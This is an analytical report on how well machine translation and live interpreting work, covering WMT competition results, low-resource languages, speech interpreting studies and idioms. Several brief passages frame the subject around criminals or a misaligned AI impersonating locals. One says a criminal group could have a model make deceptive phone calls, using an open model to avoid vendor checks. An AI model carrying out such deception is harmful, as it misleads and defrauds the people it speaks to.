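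In August 2025 the WMT25 organisers published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, which used only automatic metrics, and warned that it might favour systems that use such metrics to choose their output. Tencent's entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, ranked first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later judged. Its developers had trained it using two metrics closely related to ones in the ranking. Human annotators placed it eighth in Japanese, six points behind Gemini, and gave it 3.2 out of 100 in Egyptian Arabic. It was still the best of the smaller open systems in 10 pairs, but the automatic ranking had greatly exaggerated its lead.

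Replacing the metric with a newer language model does not solve the problem. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, had four models repeat the WMT25 annotators' work. The models sometimes agreed with a human annotator better than a second human did, but more often they agreed less well. In nearly every language, agreement between models and people, and among people, was too low by the usual standard to support even tentative conclusions. The models were particularly bad at finding minor errors, which matter more as translations improve because the best systems now differ mainly in these errors.

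### The 2026 competition

WMT26, held in Budapest at the end of October 2026, made two changes to its human evaluation, reflected in the subtitle of its official report, "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". In contrastive evaluation, people judge multiple translations at once (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026), which should make small differences easier to notice. Dynamic sampling was meant to let people judge every entry except obviously broken ones, according to the plan WMT (2026) published beforehand. In 2025, automatic metrics had decided which systems people would judge. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors in the data that the organisers released, which covers 48 systems. Annotators called about half of those errors major.

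A third change makes 2026 harder to compare with 2025. WMT encouraged the translators who wrote the references to use post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation rather than translating from scratch, and it planned to leave many language pairs with no human reference. For 16 pairs, Kanojia and colleagues supplied automatically selected "pseudo-references". The 2025 round is therefore the better test of a machine against an unaided professional, even though its models are now old.

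The 2026 round did compare the two ways of working, but with an automatic judge. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to look for errors in every entry. The model reads each translated passage once beside the original to check the meaning and once alone to check the language. It then reads the whole document to check that names and terms are consistent. Kim and colleagues ranked the systems in 21 language pairs before the human scores came out.

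Post-edited human translations had the best average rank of any entry, 1.3. Human translations from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the table, behind GPT 5.5 (4.6) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (10.5). The two human averages come from mostly different languages, but Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese had both kinds of human translation. In both language pairs, the post-edited version ranked first and the from-scratch version fifteenth.

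A language model produced this ranking, and Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for it. One is that the judge was right, because post-edited text is more polished and a translation from scratch is closer to a first draft. The other is that a language model with no reference to compare against scores translations too high when they follow the structure of the original, as post-edited machine output does, and too low when they make the freer choices of a person translating from scratch. If so, the judge was biased, and it probably also scored the machine translations too high. Kim and colleagues say only human judgments could decide between the two.

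Some evidence from human ratings suggests that post-editing improves on raw machine translation. In *LocQE* (Haemmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026), annotators scored English-to-German translations from a company's own files. They scored the final, human-edited version higher than the original machine translation 61% of the time and lower 14% of the time. These were ordinary business translations, and the gap may be smaller with the newest models.

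A company can easily pay a post-editor for this improvement. But a criminal group that wants the best possible text takes on some of the risk it avoided by not hiring an interpreter, because a post-editor reads the whole message and might report it.

Models have also improved a lot since 2025. In Tencent's test on 20 of the WMT26 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5 out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.2, while Microsoft Translator, an established translation service, scored 66.5. These scores are again automatic, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which got the top score of 92.6, was also one of the two judges. With another company's model as the only judge, its lead on this test disappeared, and Claude overtook it on a separate test of 64 lower-resource languages. The gap between the best models and the older service remained when the judge changed, so it is probably real, but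 the ranking among the best models is not very reliable.

Tencent's WMT26 figures exclude translation from English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, the three smallest languages in the competition.

### Why small languages are harder

Models have few examples of small languages to learn from. A word that appears a million times in English text may have a Ladin equivalent that appears only twice on the internet. Text that comes with a translation is rarer still. For many small languages, the longest such text is the Bible, which gives a model little help in translating documents such as loan agreements.

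Inconsistent spelling leaves the model with even fewer examples of each written form. If a word occurs 300 times in the training text, split about evenly among three spellings, the model has about 100 examples of each and has to learn that they are the same word. Small languages often have no agreed standard spelling, or have several competing ones. Ladin, spoken by about 30,000 people in the Dolomites in northern Italy, has different written forms in different valleys. Ligurian, the traditional language of Genoa and the surrounding coast, also has rival spelling systems.

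Systems can use the wrong alphabet even in a big language such as Serbian, which is written in both Cyrillic and Latin. At WMT25, several systems produced Latin text when the task called for Cyrillic. Some annotators scored these passages 90 and others scored them 10.

Tokenization also puts small languages at a disadvantage. A model reads text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 or more. Developers build the list from the most common strings in a sample of training text that is mostly in big languages. A common English word is usually one token, while a Northern Sámi word may be split into four or five fragments that mean nothing by themselves. The model has to learn the word from that sequence of fragments, with far fewer examples than it had for English. Northern Sámi text also takes up more tokens, so it costs more to process.

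A tokenizer can also split words in unhelpful places. In Northern Sámi, a consonant in the middle of a word can change with the grammar, so *guolli* is "a fish" and *guoli* is "of a fish", whereas English keeps *fish* whole in *fish's*. A tokenizer may split the two Sámi forms differently and hide that they are related.

Models that are weak in a small language tend to write in a larger neighbouring one instead. At WMT25, systems that were supposed to write Maasai often wrote Swahili. Some output that should have been in Marathi was partly or mostly Hindi, and some Kannada output contained the script used for Hindi. An outsider who knew none of these languages would be unlikely to notice.

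### Egyptian Arabic

Arabic has this problem even though an enormous amount of text is written in it. Newspapers, contracts and official letters across the Arab world use Modern Standard Arabic, which nobody grows up speaking. At home and in text messages, about 100 million Egyptians use Egyptian Arabic, which has different everyday words and grammar. Models learn mostly from text in the standard form.

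The WMT25 task called for translations into Egyptian Arabic, but Almaghout and colleagues report that about 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators were told to give zero for the wrong language or variety, and did so very consistently. The four language models tested as evaluators had the same instructions but gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right, so anyone relying on those scores would have missed the error.

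In Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 scored 77.0, almost level with the human reference at 78.5, and Cohere's Command A scored 74.0. Gemini, which won nearly everywhere else, scored 60.6, and many systems scored below 4. The choice of model therefore mattered far more there than in Ukrainian, where the best and worst systems that people judged were only about 10 points apart.

This failure matters more to a criminal who wants to pass as a local than to a company that is openly foreign. An educated Egyptian can read a warranty in Modern Standard Arabic, and would expect to, but a message in it that claims to come from a cousin in Alexandria would look absurd.

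### Maasai

Even testing a model is hard in a language like Maasai, which more than a million people in Kenya and Tanzania speak. At WMT25, Gemini came first in Maasai with a score of 9.8 out of 100, and the human reference came second with 9.6.

Taken literally, this would mean that a professional translator produced almost worthless Maasai. That is possible, since qualified translators are hard to find for a language with a small market. The translator and the four annotators may instead have used different dialects or spellings, or the annotators may have misunderstood the scale. The annotators' scores for the same passages had a correlation of 0.17, the lowest in the competition, so they barely agreed on which passages were better.

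Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai machine translations largely unusable, and they may well be right, given how often the systems lapsed into Swahili. But a test on which a professional scores less than 10 points cannot establish how good the machines are. Gemini's first place in Maasai should therefore not count in its favour, although it is included in the 14 pairs where Gemini was in the top group and the 10 where it matched or beat a human. Without Maasai, Gemini matched or beat the human reference in 9 of 14 pairs.

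### What dictionaries, grammars and synthetic data add

WMT26 included Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi in its competition for the first time. About 25,000 people in northern Norway, Sweden and Finland speak Northern Sámi. All three languages have very little text for a model to learn from, but linguists have described them well, so developers can try giving a model a dictionary or grammar directly.

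A dictionary is the simplest aid. Software looks up each word of the source text and adds the entries to the prompt, and the model builds a sentence from them. This helps most with rare nouns, which a model is otherwise likely to invent, and less with grammar. A Northern Sámi dictionary lists *guolli* but may not list its inflected form *guoli*, so translating out of Sámi also requires a program to trace inflected words back to their basic forms.

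Current models can read hundreds of pages at once, so a prompt can also include a grammar book. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested this with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian Papua and almost no presence online. They gave models a linguist's grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked for new translations. The models could translate to some extent, but did worse than Tanzer, who had studied the same material. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro translated about as well as Tanzer, though a person who has read one grammar book is still far from fluent.

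Seth Aycock and colleagues later tested which parts of the Kalamang book helped models translate. Nearly all of the benefit came from the translated example sentences rather than the explanations of grammar. If this holds generally, an outsider with a small budget would do better to pay a speaker to translate a few thousand sentences before paying a linguist to describe the grammar.

Entrants at WMT26 tried several of these approaches. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a system from Frontull and colleagues that gives a language model explicit linguistic knowledge. For Northern Sámi, Flammie Pirinen entered an older kind of software that translates with dictionaries and hand-written rules, so it doesn't need a large body of text.

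The other approach is to make more training text. In back-translation, a developer uses a machine to translate real Ladin sentences into English, then trains the model to translate that English back into the original Ladin. The English may be clumsy, but the model learns its Ladin from sentences that people wrote. This only works if some Ladin text already exists.

Developers can also generate both sides. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, describe how Cohere trained a model for 50 languages in this way. The model translates a difficult document, a second model marks the errors and a third corrects them. The second and third repeat this up to ten times, until no major error is left. Cohere then trains the first model to prefer the corrected version over its own. This step raised the average score over 14 languages from 76.2 to 80.1, by a language model's judgment.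 (Tom Kocmi also runs the WMT competition, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.)

Cohere next let the model practise freely while another language model scored its attempts. Some qualities improved, but translations into a few low-resource languages got worse because the scoring model was not good enough in those languages. Cohere needed another round of training to fix this. Synthetic data can therefore refine what models have already learned about a language and pass it on to other models, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of them has, so it should help more with Icelandic than with Maasai.

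Automatic judges have the same weakness, and Kim and colleagues' ranking contains a likely example. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had an average rank of 18.4 over the 21 pairs, but the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, ranked it first in Ladin. The human translation from scratch came fifteenth in Ladin and twentieth in Ligurian. It is more likely that the judge cannot recognise good Ladin than that GPT OSS 120B is the best system for translating into it.

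Finding out whether a model can write Ladin requires asking people who speak it. WMT lists a Ladin cultural institute and a council for Ligurian heritage among the partners that helped with its test translations and judging. A company could get the same kind of help, but an outsider who wants to avoid local people would have to use the model without knowing how well it works.

### How many people speak the languages that models handle badly?

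Nobody has tested how well models translate most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so any answer is a rough estimate. In 2009 the language catalogue Ethnologue counted 389 languages with at least a million native speakers each, whose native speakers made up 94% of the world's population. If that share is still about the same, the other 6%, or about 500 million people, grew up with one of the thousands of smaller languages. Models probably translate nearly all of these badly, except for a few, such as Icelandic, that have the support of a state and a publishing industry.

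The count should also include some larger languages. Tencent's new model officially supports 102 languages, and its automatic scores for the lower-resource ones, such as Somali and Pashto, are mostly high. About 300 languages with more than a million speakers are not on its list. Assuming they average three million speakers each, they add 900 million people, for a total of about 1.4 billion. This is probably too high, since Gemini translated very well into Bhojpuri, which is not on the list either. A reasonable range is half a billion to 1.4 billion people, or 6% to 17% of the world. This leaves out people who speak a poorly handled dialect of a well-handled language, such as many Arabic speakers.

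Most speakers of small languages also know a bigger one, which leaves far fewer people whom an outsider cannot reach in writing at all. Many Maasai read Swahili, and practically all speakers of Ladin and Ligurian read Italian. The people who know only the small language are often old, poor or remote, and many of them do not read it.

Nahuatl and Yucatec Maya, which Cortés's interpreters spoke, are in this position today. In Mexico, about 1.7 million people speak a variety of Nahuatl and about 750,000 speak Yucatec Maya, but most of them also speak Spanish. An outsider could now write to nearly all of them in Spanish without an interpreter like Malintzin, though this would not make the writer sound like a member of their community.

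## Live interpreting of speech

Machine interpreting software translates speech during a conversation or event. Like a human interpreter, it cannot revise what the listener has already heard, whereas someone translating a letter can fix the first line after reading the last. A model that translates documents well may therefore still interpret badly.

Interpreters work in two ways. In *consecutive* interpreting, the speaker stops every so often and the interpreter repeats what was said in the other language, so everything takes about twice as long to say. Malintzin and Aguilar worked like this. In *simultaneous* interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, a few seconds behind and usually from a soundproof booth. This is so tiring that professionals work in pairs and take turns. Software does not get tired, and *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber et al., 2025)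 advises developers to copy the human techniques that would help a machine and ignore those that only help people cope with overload and exhaustion.

### Cascades and end-to-end models

Most commercial systems have been *cascades*, in which several programs each do one part of the job. Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, describe one that their university in Houston built for clinics. When a doctor speaks English, a speech recognition program turns the speech into English text. The app then corrects the text using the earlier conversation and a list of medical terms. A translation program produces Spanish text, and a speech synthesis program reads it aloud.

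Every step adds delay. The recogniser has to detect whether the speaker has finished, and a pause for breath looks much like the end of a sentence. The later programs cannot start until they have some text. LingualAI took 9.7 seconds on average to produce a translation. People usually answer each other in well under a second, so Singh and colleagues' claim that this delay fits within a typical conversational pause is hard to believe. In an 11-line scene like the ones they tested, the waits would add up to 107 seconds.

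Errors also pass from one program to the next. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) describes a speech that mentioned "raw computing power". One system's recogniser transcribed "raw" as "real" and another's as "rule", and both systems then translated the wrong word correctly into Chinese. A transcript also leaves out most of the speaker's tone, so the translation program may translate "you're leaving tomorrow" as a statement when it was a question. At the last step, the synthetic voice can stress the wrong word or read punctuation aloud.

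An *end-to-end* model translates speech with a single neural network. Software cuts the incoming sound into short slices and represents each one as numbers. The model uses these to predict the numbers for the translated speech, and a decoder turns them back into sound. Since the model works from the sound itself, it can carry over some of the speaker's tone. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* announced a speech-to-speech model in June 2026 and said it would preserve intonation, pacing and pitch.

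An end-to-end model can still misrecognize speech, and its developers then have more trouble finding the error because there may be no intermediate text to inspect. It also learns best from recordings of the same content in two languages, which are much rarer than translated documents. Users often cannot tell which design a product uses. Some end-to-end models also produce a transcript, so Ding warns that text on the screen does not prove that a product is a cascade.

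### Waiting for the verb

Simultaneous interpreting is especially hard when the two languages put words in a different order. An example is the German sentence *Der Minister hat den Antrag der Opposition nach langer Debatte abgelehnt*, which is word for word "The minister has the motion of the opposition after long debate rejected." English needs the verb near the beginning, but the German speaker says it last. Until then, the sentence could still end with *angenommen* ("accepted") instead.

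At 150 words a minute, the sentence takes 4.4 seconds. The interpreter can say "The minister" almost at once, but then has three options.

- *Wait.* The interpreter stays silent until the verb arrives, then says "rejected the opposition's motion after a long debate". At the same speed this takes another 3.2 seconds, during which the speaker has started the next sentence.
- *Guess.* If this minister rejects 90% of opposition motions (an invented figure), the interpreter can say "rejected" early and will usually be right. Over 50 such sentences, though, the listener would hear the opposite of the truth about five times.
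- *Rearrange.* An interpreter who has not yet said "The minister" can start with "The opposition's motion" after 2.8 seconds, continue with "after a long debate" and finish with "was rejected by the minister".

Rearranging is often the best choice, but it takes some planning and makes the English a little stiff. Programs can learn all three. In "Don't Until the Final Verb Wait" (2014), Alvin Grissom and colleagues trained a translation system to decide when to wait and when to predict the verb. In *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (2026), Zhang, Yang and Nakamura let language models split long sentences into shorter ones and drop less important words, as interpreters do. Combining the two techniques improved the balance between fluency and delay.

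This trade-off makes advertised delays hard to interpret. In Google's own test, Gemini 4 Live Translate, released in December 2026, started speaking after 1.83 seconds, compared with 3.20 seconds for the previous model. But GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) points out that the average word arrived later than with the previous model. A listener may hear "The minister" sooner but wait longer for "rejected". The translation company DeepL said in November 2026 that its new model had halved the median delay. According to EconoTimes' *DeepL Launches Aure v2, Says Median Translation Delay Fell 50%* (2026), DeepL did not publish the delay itself or its testing method.

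Guessing a verb before the speaker says it is safer in captions, because the software can correct a wrong word on the screen. It can correct speech only by saying more, which adds to the delay.

### Conference speeches and interviews

In *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine interpreting at a mock conference held at the University of Warsaw in June 2025. The conference had a short introduction in Polish, a 40-minute lecture in English and a question session in both languages. Two EU-accredited interpreters, two final-year interpreting students and two commercial systems interpreted it live. The systems' providers had tested the set-up beforehand and had staff on hand to fix problems.

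Two researchers then counted the errors in three samples totaling 2,073 words. The accredited interpreters made 11 errors, the students 27, and the two systems 53 and 51. That is about 5 errors per 1,000 words for the accredited interpreters and 25 for the systems.

The machines did particularly badly when the lecturer made a false start. Quoting an American claim to the Pacific, the lecturer began "America is...", said "sorry", and started again with "The Pacific is our ocean." The accredited interpreters gave only the corrected version. One machine produced only the word "one". The other translated the remark into Polish as an apology from America and a request that listeners go around the Pacific.

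The comparison used one lecture and four human interpreters, and the researchers seem to have known which transcripts came from machines. The totals also count small and large errors equally, although Korybski and colleagues say the machines' errors were more often serious. Even so, a fivefold difference is too large to blame on the judges. The main reason for caution is that the systems are now a year and a half old.

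Ding tested newer systems in February 2026, with many more interpreters. Five commercial products and 26 people (14 professionals and 12 advanced students) interpreted two recordings from English into Chinese. The recordings were a prepared speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Two experienced interpreters, one of them Ding, judged the results, counting five minor errors as one major error.

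On the two halves of the prepared speech, the best system beat 22 and 21 of the 26 students. On the two halves of the interview, the same system beat only 3 and 6. Another system did better on the second half of the interview, beating 10. Two of the five systems did worse than every student on every part, so an outsider who picked a system at random would have had a 40% chance of getting one of those two.

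Speakers in an interview repeat themselves, change direction and rely on what has just been said. Amodei described the steady progress of models as a "march", and four of the five systems translated the word as the month of March. When Amodei thanked the interviewer "for having me" and the interviewer replied "Not at all", the best system merged the two remarks, so that in Chinese Amodei gave thanks for not having to attend in person. None of the 26 people made either mistake.

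The interview was also faster than the speech, and there was only one recording of each, so the difference may partly reflect the two speakers. The scoring also favoured the machines, because Ding assessed the final on-screen text after the systems had finished revising it, and did not count delay or the quality of a synthetic voice. The human interpreters had to get it right the first time, though they had a live transcript in half of their performances.

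Machines and people with similar scores made different errors. In the second half of the prepared speech, the best system left out no minor details, while the eight best people left out about six each, plus four or five items from lists. But the system made four major errors of meaning, compared with an average of 1.2 for those eight people. A diplomat would probably prefer the omissions, because errors of meaning give the listener false information that sounds as fluent as the rest.

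Automatic scoring can hide this difference. In *Comparing Machine and Human Simultaneous Interpreting*, presented at WMT26, Pan and Seeber tested four machine systems against professionals in five target languages, using re-enacted conference scenes. Ding reports that the machines typically covered more of the original than the professionals did. But Pan and Seeber caution that their measure can count an interpreter's sensible shortening as an omission. They calibrated their metrics on experts' ratings of the human interpreters, and no expert rated the machines. In *EviSI* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues likewise warn that metrics designed for written translation may not reliably distinguish faithful adaptations from mistakes. The result is therefore good evidence that machines leave little out, but weaker evidence that they interpret well.

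Some studies give the machine a written transcript instead of speech. *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output* (Ioannidis, 2026) compares official Greek interpreting in the European Parliament with the output of a text translation system. This is useful for studying style, but it doesn't test whether a machine can recognise speech or time the start of its translation.

### Doctors and patients

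In a clinic, the interpreter translates after each speaker's turn, which should suit a machine better. Singh and colleagues wrote three scenes between an ear, nose and throat doctor and a patient, 33 lines in total, and had English and Spanish speakers act them out. LingualAI and two certified medical interpreters translated every line. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings from 1 to 5. They weren't told which translations came from LingualAI, but they could probably tell from its synthetic voice.

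The study used a *non-inferiority* test to check whether LingualAI could plausibly be worse than the interpreters by more than a fixed margin, here 0.30 points. Because the true gap might be larger than the average gap in the sample, the researchers calculated an upper limit for each gap. LingualAI passed only if that limit was below 0.30.

| Quality | LingualAI's shortfall | Upper limit | Passed? |
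|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | No |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Clinical confidence | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

The app also failed on pacing, intonation and overall quality. Most of its problems were in the voice, which paused in odd places and sounded mechanical when the doctor was trying to be reassuring.

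The passes on terminology and meaning are encouraging but do not show that the app is safe. The lines were short and scripted, and the median rating was 5 out of 5 for every quality, so the test had little room to separate good from very good. The raters agreed only modestly (0.31, where 1 is perfect). As with written translation, a high average can also include rare but serious errors. If one line out of 33 fell from 5 to 1, the average would drop by only 0.12. The raters scored separate clips, so the 9.7-second wait did not affect their scores.

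Real doctors are harder to interpret than actors. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with interpreters who had medical training, using 14 passages from recorded appointments, including the "ah"s and "um"s. A researcher read the passages into the app, while the interpreters heard the original recordings. Other translators translated the results back, and a clinician judged which errors mattered medically. The app made medically important errors in 33.3% of its translations, and the interpreters in 4.8% of theirs.

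The app got 2 of 14 passages wrong in Spanish and in Vietnamese, 7 in Swahili and 8 in Burmese. In Amharic it got 4 wrong and the interpreter got 3 wrong, so the interpreter was barely better. These figures are rough because there were only 14 passages and one interpreter per language. Some counts may also be wrong, since the clinician was supposed to review only passages that already had a language error, yet the table lists 4 language errors and 8 clinical errors in Burmese. Some miscounting would not erase the overall gap between the app and the interpreters, but it might change the results for single languages.

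Clinics are still interested because of the price. Singh and colleagues estimate that ten minutes of LingualAI costs 3 or 4 cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video.

### The accuracy illusion

Fantinuoli (2026) argues in *Bridging the Usability Gap* that machine interpreting would still often fail even if the remaining errors disappeared. Systems can do well on tests of single sentences but be unable to keep a conversation going, which Fantinuoli calls the "accuracy illusion". In Fantinuoli's example, a system at a business meeting gets all the names and figures right, but it is two turns behind, cannot identify which document "this proposal" refers to, and flattens the tone that would show whether a decision is final. People start interrupting each other and eventually switch to bad English.

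According to Fantinuoli, human interpreters prevent this by asking speakers to repeat themselves, saying when they are unsure, watching the room and managing whose turn it is, none of which current systems do. Each of these differences is worth checking against the speech models released in 2026, because the companies that sell translation models also sell conversational models with different abilities.

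On the same day in May, OpenAI released a voice assistant, GPT-Realtime-2, and a model that only translates, GPT-Realtime-Translate. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes an assistant that can follow instructions, handle interruptions and tell users when it is having trouble. Google also separates assistants from translation models. Its developer guide, *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, explains that Gemini 3.5 Live Translate takes no instructions and translates continuously without waiting for turns, so a hospital cannot instruct it to ask for clarification when a dose is unclear.

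**Asking for repetition.** A developer could instead have a conversational model interpret consecutively and instruct it to ask speakers to repeat anything unclear. OpenAI Developer Community's *New Realtime Voice Models in the API* (2026) lists handling unclear audio among the topics in the guide to GPT-Realtime-2. The inability to ask is therefore a limitation of the translation products, not of speech models in general. It also matters less at a conference, where a human interpreter in a booth can rarely stop the speaker either.

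**Signalling doubt** is harder. Fantinuoli suggests instructing the system to add a word such as "approximately", or leave something out, when the recogniser's confidence falls below a threshold such as 0.75. In Ding's results, 4 of the best system's 5 major errors in the second half of the prepared speech came from speech recognition, so a perfect detector of misheard words might have caught most of them. In the first half of the interview, only 2 of its 11 major errors came from speech recognition. The mistake with "march", for example, came after the recogniser had got the word right.

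Catching that kind of error requires checking whether the sentence makes sense. In one case, a speech recogniser transcribed "engineering leads" as "engineering leaks", and Chinese listeners heard about an information leak at Anthropic. A strong language model given the rest of the interview would probably detect that something was wrong, but the check would take time, and simultaneous interpreting allows little delay.

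According to Google's guide, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate accepts only audio, to keep delays short. OpenAI's *GPT Realtime Translate* also lists images and video as unsupported. Google's conversational models do accept video, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) advertises "proactive video" and smart glasses. A camera could show a model who is speaking and which document somebody is pointing at, but telling whether a long silence means agreement or offence requires knowledge of local manners that a camera doesn't supply.

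Memory would also help with "this proposal". GPT-Realtime-2 can hold 128,000 tokens of a conversation in its context, eight times as many as GPT-Realtime-Translate. Background material also helps a little. Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026) gave their simultaneous translation system a list of likely words and some translated examples from the same field. This raised its score on an automatic metric by 1.03 points, compared with 5.82 points from their other improvements since the previous year.

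**Managing turns.** Conversational models can detect pauses and stop talking when someone interrupts. But their makers designed them mainly for one person talking to an assistant, and an interpreter has to manage two people talking to each other. Sometimes that means interrupting a minister who has talked for four minutes without a break. The model would need permission to do this, preferably from both sides before the meeting starts, and would need to judge when interrupting is worth the annoyance.

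Fantinuoli is therefore largely right about products sold for translation, but less clearly so about what a well-designed interpreting system could do with existing models. None of the comparisons above tested a conversational model with a camera, a long memory and permission to interrupt. Such a system might do much better than the ones in Warsaw, or it might ask so many questions that it annoys everyone.

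It is also unclear how much these failings stop people from getting what they want. In research on live consultations using voice translation, health professionals said they had achieved their goal more than 80% of the time but were satisfied with the communication in only 54% of cases. Feinberg and colleagues, who cite this research, take the gap as a sign that clinicians overestimate their success, but it could also mean that clumsy interpreting was good enough for a simple appointment. To find out, researchers would have to ask the patients what they had understood.

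The argument applies mainly to human outsiders who want to speak for themselves, such as diplomats, doctors and soldiers. A misaligned AI that speaks the local language needs no interpreter and can itself ask people to repeat what they said. A criminal group can get the same advantage by giving a conversational model a goal and letting it make the phone call, which avoids the suspicious delay of translating for a human caller. OpenAI forbids using its voice models for deception and says it can halt sessions, though a group using an open model would again avoid these checks.

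### Noise, accents and several people at once

The comparisons with interpreters mostly used clean sound. Ding played recordings of native speakers with standard accents directly into each system, and the Warsaw team sent the microphone signal to the machines by cable. A phone on a table in a market also picks up traffic, music and other people's conversations.

Google says that Gemini 3.5 Live Translate can handle loud, unpredictable environments, but acknowledges in its developer guide that the model may not ignore all background sound. It gives no error rates for either statement. A buyer could learn more by recording ten minutes of speech where the system will be used and asking a bilingual person to check the translation.

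Accents cause errors because a speech recogniser learns which sounds go with which words from the speakers in its training data. If few of those speakers came from a particular region, it may transcribe one word as another. Google's guide says that heavy accents, closely related languages and rapid switches between languages can cause errors in its language detection, but that this should affect only the transcript, not the translation. That claim would be worth testing before relying on it.

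Many bilingual people mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. A Hindi speaker in an office might say *Kal meeting hai, so please report bhej dena*, meaning "There's a meeting tomorrow, so please send the report." A speech recogniser set up for English might transcribe *Kal meeting* as "call meeting". One set up for Hindi has to identify "meeting" and "report" as English. *Kal* can also mean "yesterday", and only the Hindi verb *hai* shows that the meeting has yet to happen. A person who grew up with both languages would hardly notice these difficulties.

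Some products also have to handle words that are already in the listener's language. Google's translation model stays silent by default, but developers can set it to repeat the words. Silence works well when people switch languages between sentences, but when they switch mid-sentence, the listener could miss a word such as "meeting".

When speakers overlap, the software also has to work out who said what. None of the five systems that Ding tested separated the speakers in its output. Google warns that its model may give several people the same synthetic voice during a fast exchange, or give a speaker a voice of the wrong gender. A listener who relies on the voice to tell the buyer from the seller could attribute an offer to the wrong side.

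Software that labels speakers already exists. OpenAI offers it in a separate transcription model, and Stasimioti (2026), in *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription*, reports that Meta designed a new transcription model partly for audio with several speakers. Developers could build this into an interpreting product, though it would add some delay. But a single voice cannot interpret two people at once. When people talk over each other, a human interpreter picks the more important speaker or asks them to take turns.

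### Unwritten languages

A cascade transcribes speech before translating it, so it cannot be used in the ordinary way for a language that people speak but do not normally write. Developers can invent a spelling system or represent the sounds with a phonetic alphabet, but they then need people to transcribe enough speech to train the recogniser.

End-to-end models can get around this by learning from recordings paired with translations. In 2022 Meta demonstrated a system for translating between English and Hokkien, a Chinese language with millions of speakers and no widely used standard writing system. The developers used Mandarin, a related language with plenty of text, to help create the training data. A small unwritten language without such a relative would be much harder to support. Developers would first have to record many hours of speech and find bilingual people, the same language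 brokers the system is supposed to replace, to translate it.

Speech products also cover fewer languages than text models do. Google's guide lists more than 70 languages for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, including Hausa, Khmer and Sundanese but not Somali, Yoruba, Nahuatl or Pashto. GPT-Realtime-Translate also accepts more than 70 languages but speaks only 13, so an outsider can use it to follow conversations in many languages in which it can't speak the outsider's reply.

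## Idiom, politeness and cultural adaptation

As a guest gets up to leave a Tamil home, the mother of the family says *kai nenachu po*, literally "wet your hands and go". She is inviting the guest to stay and eat. To respond well, an outsider needs three abilities that people often lump together as "cultural fluency". The first is understanding non-literal language such as this invitation. The second is choosing the right manner for the relationship. She would say *po* to a child or a close friend but *ponga* to an elder, so the reply should show a matching degree of respect. The third is knowing what people there commonly do and expect, for instance that they eat with their hands and wash them first.

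Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried this invitation on five open models in *VakyArth*, a test of four Indian languages. Three interpreted it as advice to go home and eat, and two as an instruction about hygiene. None of the five is among the strongest current models, but the example shows how a translation can get every word right and still fail to convey the invitation.

### Into the wolf's mouth

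Italians wish each other luck before an exam with *in bocca al lupo*, "into the wolf's mouth". A translator can render this literally, which will puzzle most English speakers. An equivalent idiom such as "break a leg", or simply "good luck", conveys the meaning immediately. The translator can also add an explanation, such as "into the wolf's mouth, which is how Italians wish you luck", but this takes longer and somewhat disrupts a quick exchange.

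"Good luck" is usually the best translation of *in bocca al lupo* ("into the wolf's mouth"), and Fantinuoli gives it as an example of what human interpreters do. It causes a small problem if the listener has to answer, because the traditional reply is *crepi* ("may it die", meaning the wolf), and some Italians think that saying thank you brings bad luck. An English speaker who hears "good luck" will say "thank you", which the software will translate as *grazie*. Nobody will mind if the speaker is openly foreign, but somebody pretending to be Italian would need to know the traditional reply.

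Fantinuoli argues that interpreting systems get common idioms right only because those idioms appeared in their training data, and that the systems cannot determine which of the three approaches a particular listener needs. This seems fair for products that only translate and take no instructions. A general-purpose language model can choose an approach if the prompt describes the listener.

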